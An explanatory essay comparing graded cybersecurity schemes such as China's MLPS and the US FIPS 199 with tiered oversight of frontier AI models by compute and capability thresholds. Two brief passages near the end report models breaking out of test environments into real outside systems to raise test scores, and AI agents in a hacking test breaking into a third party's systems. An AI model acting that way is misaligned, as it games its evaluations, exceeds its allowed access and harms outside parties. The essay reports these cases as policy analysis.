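# Lessons from Multi-Level Cybersecurity Protection Schemes for Tiered Oversight of Frontier AI

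## What graded security schemes and AI tiers are

A graded security scheme sorts computer systems by how much harm would result if someone broke into, altered or disabled them, and sets stricter requirements for higher grades. China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) has five grades and covers almost every organisation that runs a network in the country. The US government sorts its own civilian systems into three grades. Since 2023, AI companies and then legislatures have begun to sort general-purpose AI models in a similar way, attaching extra duties to the most powerful ones. A system's grade in a security scheme is its *protection level*, or level for short, and the equivalent grade for an AI model or its developer is a *tier*.

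### Why regulators grade

Protecting a computer system costs money, and so does checking that it is protected. The same rules can't suit every system, because rules strict enough for a tax database would waste effort on a canteen's online menu, and looser rules that suit the menu would leave the database vulnerable.

Chinese ministries made this case in a 2004 notice, translated by DigiChina as *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System* (2004). They complained that the country's security work had no clear priorities, and argued that grading would hold down construction costs and steer resources towards the networks on which national security, the economy and social stability depend. Radack (2004) gave much the same reasoning for the US in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization*, a bulletin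 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explaining that agencies could now rank their systems from mission-critical to less critical and spend accordingly.

Inspectors are also scarce, and China's *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007), available in English from DigiChina, explicitly reserves inspections for higher-level systems. Operators protect level 1 systems themselves, and the authorities offer guidance at level 2. The police inspect level 3 systems at least once a year and level 4 systems at least every six months. A body that the state specially appoints oversees level 5 systems.

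Graded schemes also take account of the burden on firms. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, for the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They name proportionality as one of two principles behind the design of such regimes, meaning that requirements should match both the risk an organisation poses and its capacity to comply. They worry that overly strict rules for AI developers would shut out small firms. The drawback of proportionality is that every dividing line gives operators a reason to end up just below it.

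### The steps most schemes share

The schemes use different words and give power to different people, but most of them run through roughly the same sequence.

1. Draw the system boundary. Someone decides which machines, programs and data count as one system.
2. Set the level. The operator, sometimes with a regulator's approval, judges the *impact*: the harm that would follow if outsiders read, altered or disabled the system.
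3. Apply controls. Each level comes with a *control baseline*, a default set of safeguards, which the operator puts in place and may adjust.
4. Assess. An *assessor*, in-house or independent, tests whether the safeguards exist and work.
5. Authorise or file. Either a named official decides that the system may run, or the operator registers it with the authorities.
6. Monitor. The operator keeps collecting evidence that the safeguards still work, and looks again at the level when the system changes.
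7. Enforce. Someone with power over the operator orders repairs, imposes fines or withdraws permission.

NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the process that US agencies follow, also has seven steps but divides the work differently: prepare, categorise, select controls, implement them, assess, authorise and monitor. Agencies draw the boundary during preparation. There is no enforcement step, which makes sense because agencies apply the framework to their own systems.

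The American and Chinese sequences differ most at the fifth step. In the American process, a senior official must judge that the remaining risk is acceptable to the agency, other organisations and the nation. Under the 2007 Chinese rules, an operator files its paperwork within 30 days, and the police either issue a certificate within ten working days or return the file, for example because they think the level is wrong. For a new system, the 30 days start only once it is running. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, later tightened this process. Its guidance, translated by DigiChina as *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), tells operators to set the level while designing a network and to have any new network at level 3 or above assessed before it goes live. China therefore also requires a check before launch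 at those levels, but it is an assessment, and no official has to sign for the remaining risk.

Mitch and colleagues divide a regime into four parts: institutional capacity, requirements, verification and enforcement. They found that where any one of these was underdeveloped, compliance was less consistent and security gaps were more common.

### The main schemes

MLPS dates from 1994, when China's State Council ordered graded protection in one short article of *中华人民共和国计算机信息系统安全保护条例* (1994), a regulation on the security of computer information systems. The council put the Ministry of Public Security in charge and left it to work out the levels with other departments. In June 2007, the ministry and three other bodies issued detailed rules that told operators to grade their own systems and register any at level 2 or above. (The 2004 notice had started registration at level 3.) The Cybersecurity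 Law, in force since June 2017, made the scheme a statutory duty for all "network operators". According to Covington's *China Seeks Public Comments for Draft Regulations on Cybersecurity Multi-level Protection Scheme* (2018), a law firm's note to clients, that term covers any entity that uses a network to operate or to provide services. New technical standards, known as MLPS 2.0, took effect in December 2019. They extended the scheme from conventional information systems to cloud platforms, mobile applications, connected devices and industrial control systems, according to Inside Privacy (2019).

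The scheme's legal basis is now Article 23 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2026), reports that the amendment raised the maximum fine for an ordinary operator that neglects its security duties from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) where the consequences are grave. The amendment also added an article on AI that promises state support for research, training data and computing power, but it creates no tiers for AI models.

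The American counterpart for civilian government is FISMA, a name that covers both the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which updated it in 2014. According to DOJ OIG (2025), the inspector general's office at the Justice Department, agencies secure their systems, NIST writes the standards, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) mainly provides oversight. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, grades systems as low, moderate or high impact, including those that contractors run on an agency's behalf. CISA's *FY 2025 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025), a reporting template from the federal cybersecurity agency, requires each agency to state how many systems it operates at each level. The law also requires an independent evaluation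 of every agency's security programme each year, regardless of the agency's size. Treasury OIG's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) transmits one such evaluation for a small council that oversees environmental repair after an oil spill.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, extends federal grading to cloud services that companies sell to agencies. OMB founded it in December 2011, largely so that agencies could reuse one another's security reviews, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, runs it. A provider needs the authorisation only if it wants federal customers.

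FIPS 199 excludes classified information and "national security systems", a legal category that covers most military and intelligence computing. An agency therefore has to decide first whether a system is excluded, and a checklist for that question is the first item listed in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*. An excluded system needs *accreditation*, now more often called authorisation, in which a named official decides that it may operate and accepts the remaining risk. The National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, covers private contractors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the Pentagon's part of the program. k4i's *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program* (2026) summarises an April 2026 report by Congress's audit office that found failures in the agency's risk assessment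 tools and workforce planning. China also treats classified systems separately. Its secrecy authorities supervise systems that hold state secrets, at three separate levels based on the most sensitive secret on the system.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the electric grid. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to make reliability standards mandatory, and the commission approved the first CIP standards in January 2008. The standards bind the owners and operators of the high-voltage system in the United States, and Canadian provinces have adopted versions of them. Current versions sort the computer systems that run the grid into low, medium and high impact. NERC and its regional bodies audit the companies and can fine them. Of the American schemes, NERC CIP is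 probably the closest in form to a law on AI developers, because it binds private firms whether or not they seek government contracts.

### Tiers for AI models

Tiered oversight of AI concentrates on *frontier models*, general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Legislators have mostly sorted them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once that number passes 10^25, and California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26. Developers can estimate whether a model will cross such a *compute threshold* before they finish training it, but the estimate doesn't show what the finished model can do.

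Companies had taken a different approach, basing their frameworks on *capability thresholds*. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs later. Each threshold describes something a model might become able to do, such as giving a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. The developer commits to having stronger safeguards in place when a model can do it.

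Designers of AI oversight borrow quite directly from the security schemes. Under one regime outlined by Mitch and colleagues, a developer would register a high-risk model, assess itself, receive a tier according to risk, submit a security plan, pass a review and inspection, and then face continuing audits. This closely follows the common sequence but has no separate stage for drawing the boundary. A second design would extend FedRAMP to AI developers, with high, medium and low authorisations.

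China is grading AI through technical standards. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) records that the national cybersecurity standards committee opened a consultation on 15 July 2026 on a method for classifying and grading AI applications. Mok (2026), in *Secretariat of the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of Standardization Administration*, lists the draft among new Chinese legal documents. The draft covers applications, meaning products built with AI, whereas the Western thresholds apply to the underlying model or its developer.

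### Protecting a system and protecting others from it

The procedures look alike, but the grades measure slightly different things. FIPS 199 rates the consequences of three events: unauthorised disclosure of information, unauthorised alteration or destruction of it, and disruption of access to it. Article 23 of the Chinese law, whose text appears in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* (2025), similarly aims to protect networks from interference, damage and unauthorised access, and their data from leaks, theft and tampering. Both are meant to protect the system from attackers and failures.

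Security levels account for harm to the public, but only when it results from a breach or a breakdown. Under FIPS 199, loss of life is a high impact, and the upper Chinese levels are based on harm to social order and national security. A dam's control system gets a high level because of what could happen if the wrong person took it over. The level doesn't reflect any harm the system might cause while it works as designed and the right people run it.

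A frontier model can do harm without a security breach. Suppose a paying customer talks a chatbot into helping with an attack on a hospital's network. The customer was authorised to log in, and nothing on the developer's side was stolen, altered or disabled, so all three FIPS 199 ratings stay the same. The same holds if a model working as an agent, taking actions on a user's behalf, does damage that nobody asked for. FIPS 199 was not written with such cases in mind. It recognises in a footnote that running programs need protection as well as data, but assumes for simplicity that the information on a system gives an adequate worst case, so the programs need not be graded separately. With an AI model, however, most of the concern is about what the program can do.

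Both kinds of protection apply to the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that contain everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions, so more dangerous models need stronger protection for their weights. A security level fits this risk well. The theft of a dangerous model is an unauthorised disclosure with possibly catastrophic effects, which FIPS 199 classes as high impact, and the usual safeguards against intruders are the right kind of response. These safeguards do much less to limit what a legitimate user can get out of the model.

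Security schemes do not serve only one purpose either. Covington's list of duties in the 2018 draft of new MLPS rules includes finding and blocking illegal content, which protects the public from what a network carries. But this is one item in a long list about passwords, backups, logs and malware.

The difference also affects how grades are assigned. The owner of a payroll database already knows whose records it holds and who would suffer if they leaked or were lost, and those facts decide most of its level. But a developer may not know what a new model can do until someone has tested it, and the tests may miss some capabilities.

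## Setting a level by the harm a system could cause

China's MLPS and the American FIPS 199 both set a system's level by the harm a breach or breakdown would cause. The operator assumes the breach or breakdown happens, so its likelihood does not affect the level. The schemes differ in whose harm counts and in how they combine several judgements into one level.

### China's grading standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2020), national standard GB/T 22240-2020, sets out the rules for choosing an MLPS level. An operator first decides what it is grading. The National Radio and Television Administration's *Classification guide for classified protection of broadcasting cybersecurity* (2020), which adapts the standard to radio and television, requires an information system to have an identifiable body responsible for its security, run a relatively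 independent business application, and consist of several connected resources. The national standard also fixes some boundaries in advance. For instance, the sensors and controllers that run a factory process count as one system, while the software that manages production gets its own level. A cloud provider grades its platform, and customers separately grade whatever they run on it.

The operator then works out what a breach or failure would harm, starting with the most serious possibility. It first considers national security, which in China includes political stability, national unity, economic order and cultural strength as well as territory. It next considers social order and the public interest, which include the normal running of hospitals, schools and public transport, and people's access to public services. Finally, it considers the lawful rights and interests of individuals and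 organisations.

The operator also judges how bad the damage would be. Damage is "general" if the organisation can still carry out its main functions, with small financial losses and limited effects on society. It is "serious" if the organisation's capacity drops sharply and its main functions suffer badly. "Particularly serious" damage means that the organisation can hardly perform those functions or has lost them altogether. None of these definitions contains a figure. The two answers together give the level:

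| What is harmed | Level if damage is general | Level if serious | Level if particularly serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals or organisations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Social order or the public interest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| National security | 3 | 4 | 5 |

English-language accounts do not all agree on the top right-hand cell. Reed Smith, a law firm, told clients in 2019 that particularly serious damage to individuals or organisations would put a network at level 3, but it was summarising a 2018 draft regulation. The final standard assigns level 2. Code of China's translation, *Information security technology-Classification guide for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2020), defines level 2 as covering "serious or particularly serious damage" to individuals and organisations. The National Energy Administration (2022) uses the same definition in its rules for the power industry. The broadcasting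 guide reprints the whole matrix, and all nine cells match the table above.

Regular police inspections begin at level 3. Under the final matrix, a system whose leak could ruin the lives of thousands of people would stay at level 2 unless the operator also found serious harm to the public interest. The National Radio and Television Administration partly closes this gap in its own sector with a rule that big-data platforms that serve the public and hold large amounts of personal information should, in principle, be at level 3 or above.

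An operator goes through the matrix twice, first for damage to the information on the system, such as a leak or tampering, and then for damage to the service the system provides. The two resulting levels can differ because they are based on different evidence. For a lost service, the State Administration for Market Regulation suggests looking at the area covered, the number of users or the volume of business. For damaged information, an operator might add up direct financial losses and the cost of recovering the data. The system as a whole takes the higher level.

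The operator can settle this grading alone if the result is level 1, but a result of level 2 or above is only provisional. The operator must then convene security experts and specialists in its line of business to review the grading, and send the result to its industry regulator, if it has one, for approval. The police check the grading when the operator files it, and the operator has to start again if they reject it.

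Some regulators have done much of the work of setting levels for operators. The broadcasting guide has 13 tables of recommended levels. The system that puts a national broadcaster's programmes on air belongs at level 4, because losing it could do particularly serious damage to social order. The same kind of system at a provincial, city or county station belongs at level 3. Most production and archive systems are at level 2. Stations may choose a higher level than the table gives but not a lower one, and a system with several functions takes the highest of their recommended levels. A station therefore has to identify what kind of system it runs, which is much easier than predicting how losing the system would affect social order.

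### FIPS 199's three ratings

FIPS 199 has no ranking of victims. An agency rates the harm to its operations, its assets or individuals, and makes that judgement in the context of its own work and the wider national interest. It makes a separate rating for each of three security objectives: *confidentiality* (no unauthorised disclosure), *integrity* (no improper alteration or destruction) and *availability* (no disruption of access). The standard writes the result, the security category (SC), as a formula:

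SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Each impact is low, moderate or high. NIST defines them by the effect that a loss could be expected to have:

- Low means a limited adverse effect. The organisation can still perform its main functions, though noticeably less well, and any financial loss or harm to individuals is minor.
- Moderate means a serious adverse effect. The organisation performs its main functions significantly less well, or individuals suffer significant harm that stops short of death or life-threatening injury.
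- High means a severe or catastrophic effect. The organisation can't perform one or more of its main functions, or individuals die or suffer life-threatening injuries.

Most of these words leave a good deal to judgement, as the Chinese definitions do. Death is the exception, and the two schemes treat it very differently. If a failure could kill a single person, FIPS 199 makes the impact high, the top of its scale. In the Chinese matrix, harm to individuals can't take a system above level 2 out of 5, however severe it is. To justify a higher level, an operator has to argue that the death would also damage social order, the public interest or national security.

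An agency first applies the formula to each type of information on a system, such as medical records or contract documents. For public information, it may mark confidentiality as "not applicable". It then combines the ratings using the *high-water mark*, taking the highest rating for each objective across all the types. In NIST's example, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low for all three. The system as a whole therefore gets the same ratings as the contract information. An agency can't use "not applicable" when rating a whole system, because every system has passwords and internal settings that need at least some protection.

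Under FIPS 199, a system keeps three ratings. A companion standard from 2006, FIPS 200, reduces them to one by applying the high-water mark a second time. A system is high-impact if any rating is high, moderate-impact if its highest rating is moderate, and low-impact if all three are low. This single grade determines which control baseline the system gets.

### A hospital appointment system under both schemes

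Suppose a large public hospital lets patients book appointments online. The system stores each patient's name, telephone number and identity number, and the clinic and time they chose.

In China, the hospital would grade the booking application together with its servers and database. A leak could reveal that someone was attending a psychiatric or cancer clinic, which is arguably serious damage to an individual, so the information is level 2. If the system went down, many people would have trouble getting a public service, but the hospital could still treat patients and take bookings by telephone. That is general damage to the public interest, which is also level 2. The system's overall level is the higher of the two, in this case level 2, and the hospital has to arrange an expert review, get approval from the health authorities and file with the police.

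The Guangdong Computer Information Network Security Association's *Guidelines for classified Protection of Information System of Medical Institutions* (2023) gives hospitals in Guangdong province more specific advice. It sorts hospital software by function and gives each type a service score based on the hospital's size and standing. China ranks its hospitals as primary, secondary or tertiary, with the largest in the tertiary class. An appointment management system scores 1 in a primary hospital and 2 in the other two classes. The system that registers outpatients on arrival scores 1 in a primary hospital, 2 in a secondary hospital and 3 in a tertiary hospital. A system's final level is the higher of its service score and a separate information score.

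Our large hospital's appointment system is therefore at level 2, provided a leak would do no more than general damage to the public interest, and its outpatient registration system is at level 3. But many hospitals handle both in one system. The guide advises hospitals to grade systems together if they can manage them together, and the combined system would be at level 3. So the level depends partly on how the hospital organises its software, even though the patients and data are the same.

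The Guangdong scores also differ from the national matrix in one respect, by giving any harm to individuals an information score of 1, even when it is particularly serious. For example, a leak from a primary hospital's appointment system might seriously harm patients but nobody else. Both of the system's scores would then be 1, which would put it at level 1. The national matrix, which the same guide reprints, would put it at level 2. Someone outside the hospital would look at the grading at level 2, but not at level 1.

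Now suppose that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a federal agency with its own hospitals, runs the same system. It might reasonably rate it like this:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' bookings | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Clinic opening hours | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

A leak would significantly harm patients but not endanger their lives. Tampering could make people miss treatment, though staff would probably notice soon. An outage would be a nuisance. Overall, the system is moderate-impact, the middle of three grades, which is roughly comparable to its level in the Chinese scheme.

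The two schemes give different results if the hospital adds urgent cancer referrals to the system. A lost or altered referral could now lead to a patient's death, so the integrity rating rises to high, and the availability rating probably does too. This makes the system high-impact overall. In the Chinese scheme, even if a failure might kill a few patients, the system stays at level 2 unless the hospital also finds serious damage to the public interest.

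### What the high-water mark gains and loses

The high-water mark is easy to apply. Officials don't have to decide how many moderate harms equal a high one, or whether secrecy matters more than a working service. An agency also can't hide a dangerous component among harmless ones, as it could if the rule averaged their ratings. Attackers look for the most valuable thing on a system, so it makes sense to give the whole system the protection that thing needs.

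The drawback is that a high rating on one attribute can raise the requirements for all the others. After the hospital adds cancer referrals, a leak is no worse than before, yet the hospital must start from the high-impact baseline for confidentiality as well. In FIPS 199, NIST gives the more extreme example of a control system that distributes electricity to a large military installation. Its sensor readings are not secret, but false or missing readings could be disastrous. The plant's managers rate the system moderate for confidentiality and high for the other two objectives, and the second high-water mark then makes the overall rating high.

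Three objectives with three possible ratings give 27 combinations, which the overall label reduces to three. One combination is low-impact, 7 are moderate-impact and 19 are high-impact. Real systems aren't spread evenly over the 27, but the label "high" clearly covers very different problems. An inspector who sees only the label can't tell whether the main danger is a leak or an outage, and these call for different safeguards. For example, keeping more copies of the data helps protect against an outage but increases the risk of a leak.

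The rule is also less cautious than it looks, because taking the maximum ignores how harms add up. A system with ten types of information, each rated moderate, is still rated moderate even if losing all ten at once would be catastrophic. FIPS 199 allows the agency to raise the rating, but the agency has to notice the problem itself. In the electricity example, the rule gives a low rating for confidentiality, and the managers raise it to moderate because they worry about disclosing system-level information.

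National security systems, which FIPS 199 excludes, follow CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. It uses the same three objectives and the same three ratings but does not reduce a system's ratings to one. A system that is moderate for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability keeps those ratings, and officials choose safeguards for each objective separately. This fits the safeguards to the danger much better, but it takes more expertise because officials have to handle up to 27 kinds of system, where civilian agencies have three. The Chinese scheme is somewhere in between. It gives a system one overall level, but the report template in the Guangdong guide has separate spaces for the information level and the service level, so a reader can see which of them decided the result.

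A deeper objection is that systems on a shared network can't sensibly have separate levels. Route Fifty's *When systems are connected, can any be called low impact?* raised this in 2009, after the Cyber Secure Institute, a group that commented on federal security policy, criticised NIST's latest recommendations. An unimportant system gets weak defences, so a skilled attacker may break into it first and use it to reach more important systems from the inside. The article also pointed out that a database of personal details might be rated low or moderate because nothing in it is classified, even though criminals want such data.

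The objection is right about how attackers behave, and impact grading as usually practised misses this. An agency rating a staff canteen's website considers the loss of the website, but probably not the payroll server on the same network. But if every system were rated by the most important thing an attacker could reach from it, nearly all would be high-impact, and agencies would lose the savings that grading is meant to provide. The article concluded that matching safeguards to risk still made sense, and that the hard part was giving a single system a meaningful risk level.

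Both schemes deal with part of the problem. FIPS 199 requires agencies to protect password files, network routing tables and encryption keys as strongly as the most sensitive information on the system. Under the broadcasting guide, a cloud platform's level should not be lower than that of any system it hosts or will host. These rules cover resources that other systems depend on, but they do little about the risk from a weakly defended connected system, which operators have to handle by separating networks.

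### China's draft standard for AI applications

China's July 2026 draft for grading AI applications comes from TC260, the committee that also maintains the MLPS grading standard. According to China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), developers and operators would use the draft in two stages.

They would first classify the application in three ways. The *scenario* is the setting in which people use it, such as finance, health care or education. The *task* is what it does there, such as generating content, supporting a decision or controlling something autonomously. Its *intelligence capabilities* are its ability and autonomy. This stage identifies the kinds of risk the application poses. An appendix lists risks in five areas: computer systems, information, the physical world, people's thinking together with wider knock-on effects, and ethics.

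The second stage assigns a grade, based on how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be. There are five grades: low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. If the assessments differ, the whole application gets the strictest grade.

The last rule is the high-water mark again, and it has the same weakness. An inspector can't tell from the grade alone what to check. A companion chatbot might be graded "major" because lonely users could become dependent on it, and a warehouse robot because it could crush someone. The classification from the first stage helps, as long as the operator keeps it on file with the grade.

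Counting likelihood is the larger departure from MLPS and FIPS 199. It is attractive for AI because almost any chatbot could conceivably contribute to something terrible, so a grade based on severity alone might put them all at the top. But likelihood is hard to estimate for products that are a few months old. Counting it can also make the grading circular. Good safeguards make harm less likely, so an application assessed with its safeguards in place gets a lower grade, which may then require fewer safeguards. A scheme can avoid this by having operators estimate likelihood as if the safeguards were absent. MLPS and FIPS 199 avoid it by assuming that the breach has happened.

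The draft grew out of a broader policy document. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European readers, reports that the September 2025 edition introduced five levels of AI risk based on scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and listed the grading standard as work in progress. The draft uses the task in place of scale. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published two months after the draft, keeps scale, so the committee's two documents still differ. Scale should matter, because an error in a product with 100 million users does more damage than the same error in one with a thousand.

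TC260 may not settle this soon. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the 14-month window unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* lists the same date. The year could be a misprint, since 13 September 2026 was 60 days after the release on 15 July, and 60 days is a common length for consultations on Chinese standards.

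In July 2026, China's industry ministry approved a separate standard on managing AI risks, which takes effect on 1 November 2026. Song (2026), in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, reports that the standard asks organisations that develop or use AI to grade the risks they find as low, medium, high or severe. A small financial loss or some damage to an organisation's reputation counts as low, while a halt to its key business or a leak of its critical data counts as severe. Like FIPS 199, these examples focus on harm to the organisation. However, the standard grades individual risks, and a single AI system will usually have several.

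### Why a general-purpose model is hard to grade by impact

TC260's draft grades applications because an application gives an assessor most of what they need to grade impact. If a hospital uses a chatbot to decide which patients should see a doctor first, an assessor can find out who depends on it, what happens when it is wrong and who is responsible for it. MLPS similarly requires the systems it grades to run a relatively independent business application. Regulators can also write tables of recommended grades for common cases, as the broadcasting regulator did. TC260 seems to be moving that way. In July 2026 it sought participants to help draft AI security documents for finance, health care and broadcasting, according to China Briefing.

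A general-purpose model has no such setting. The same model can suggest recipes, sort patients, write software and run a company's email account, often on the same day for unrelated customers. An assessor who tries to apply the MLPS matrix to the model itself therefore can't determine who would be harmed.

The assessor could grade the model by its worst possible use, applying the high-water mark to everything the model might ever do. This would probably put every capable model in the top tier, and the tiers would no longer separate the models that need the most attention from the rest. Grading by typical use would rate models too low, because most people ask for help with homework or emails, and the rare user who wants help with a weapon would hardly affect the result. The developer could instead declare an intended use, as the makers of medical devices do, but customers are free to build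 something else with the model, and developers would have good reason to declare something harmless.

The rule for cloud platforms looks like a better precedent. Like a model, a cloud platform has no fixed use, so the broadcasting regulator ties the platform's level to the systems it hosts. A model could similarly take the highest grade of any application built on it. If the hospital's chatbot had a "major" grade, the model underneath would need safeguards to match. This would work quite well for failures that spread from the model to its applications, such as an outage or tampering that disrupts every product at once.

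The cloud rule would work less well for misuse. A cloud provider can ask its customers, who grade their own systems, what level they need, but a criminal who uses a model to write malware doesn't register an application or grade it. Many developers also publish their models' weights, and then they can't know what people build with them. And a new model has no applications on the day it is finished, so the cloud rule would give it the lowest tier just when its developer knows least about it.

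Some harm occurs before a model has any application. TC260 acknowledges this in its 2026 framework, which separates risks inherent in models from risks in how people apply them. The framework cites industry reports of models that broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. Nobody had yet deployed those models in a product, so there was no scenario to classify and there were no users to count.

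One arrangement in the cloud rules carries over to AI more easily. The provider grades its platform, the customer grades its own system, and neither grade replaces the other. An AI regime could likewise grade the hospital's chatbot by the harm it might do in the hospital, and give the underlying model its own tier. The model's tier would have to depend on something that stays the same whatever people build with it. Legislators and developers have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train the model or the abilities it shows in tests.

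## Setting an AI model's tier by compute or measured capability

An inspector could in principle check a developer's figure for training compute against records of the chips used. Capability is harder to establish because someone has to test a model that already exists. The two methods are connected. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, describes the companies' capability-based frameworks as a foundation for the laws in Europe, California and New York, even though those laws rely mainly on compute.

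### Compute thresholds in law

For *pretraining*, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, developers commonly estimate the number of operations like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. The EU and California also count training after pretraining.

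Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the "systemic risk" tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the model stays in the tier if the Commission rejects the argument.

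The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A developer can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation. The legal test in the EU is therefore capability, and a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to meet it.

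California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works more mechanically. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates, it is a *large* frontier developer and has more duties, including publishing a framework with its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state therefore uses compute and revenue to decide which companies must sort their models by capability. New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to bring it close to California's law, uses the same compute and revenue figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

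California's threshold is a *bright-line criterion*, a fixed test that leaves the developer no room for judgement. It is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but the state cannot correct a mistake about a particular model. The EU can exempt a harmless model through rebuttal and add a dangerous one through designation. In California, a state department will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

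### Capable models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), gives the figure alongside data on how its models had improved. Some of the models below the threshold set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some had used considerably less compute than the threshold, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

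*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, points to a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes training after pretraining. That would rule out the explanation that Anthropic counted only pretraining. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That seems plausible, and if so, California's law still covers Anthropic as a company. But the duties to publish safety information about a new model and to report serious incidents apply only to models above the threshold.

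IT之家 reports that, in McCandlish's view, relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. In that incident, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke into a third party's systems.

The threshold misses capable models because it measures only the number of operations, not how well a developer uses them. Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, and an equally capable one would take 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.7 × 10^24 over the following two years. A model with the same capabilities would therefore drop out of California's tier after one year and fall below the EU threshold after three.

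A developer can also add a great deal of capability after pretraining through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. This is a problem for another measure, pretraining *loss*, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed as a basis for limits on AI development. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost identical losses, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison between models is rough because the evaluators used different test settings, but a tier based on loss would clearly have missed much of what reinforcement learning added.

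Anthropic has responded partly by proposing a lower compute threshold. It supported a threshold of 10^26 in California as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

Lowering the compute threshold would help only temporarily. If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress. Each cut also brings in more models that pose little danger, although a revenue condition would spare small firms. Compute is therefore better suited to deciding which models a developer must test than to deciding how dangerous they are. Once a model has been tested, it makes little sense to let compute override the results.

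### How developers define capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate levels for several kinds of misuse and a section on AI research and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of four thresholds. These are the versions in use in late 2026:

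| Developer | Version | Dangers with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; new types of these weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |

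OpenAI's version is the oldest. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company promised to revise the framework to reflect what future models can do and where they operate.

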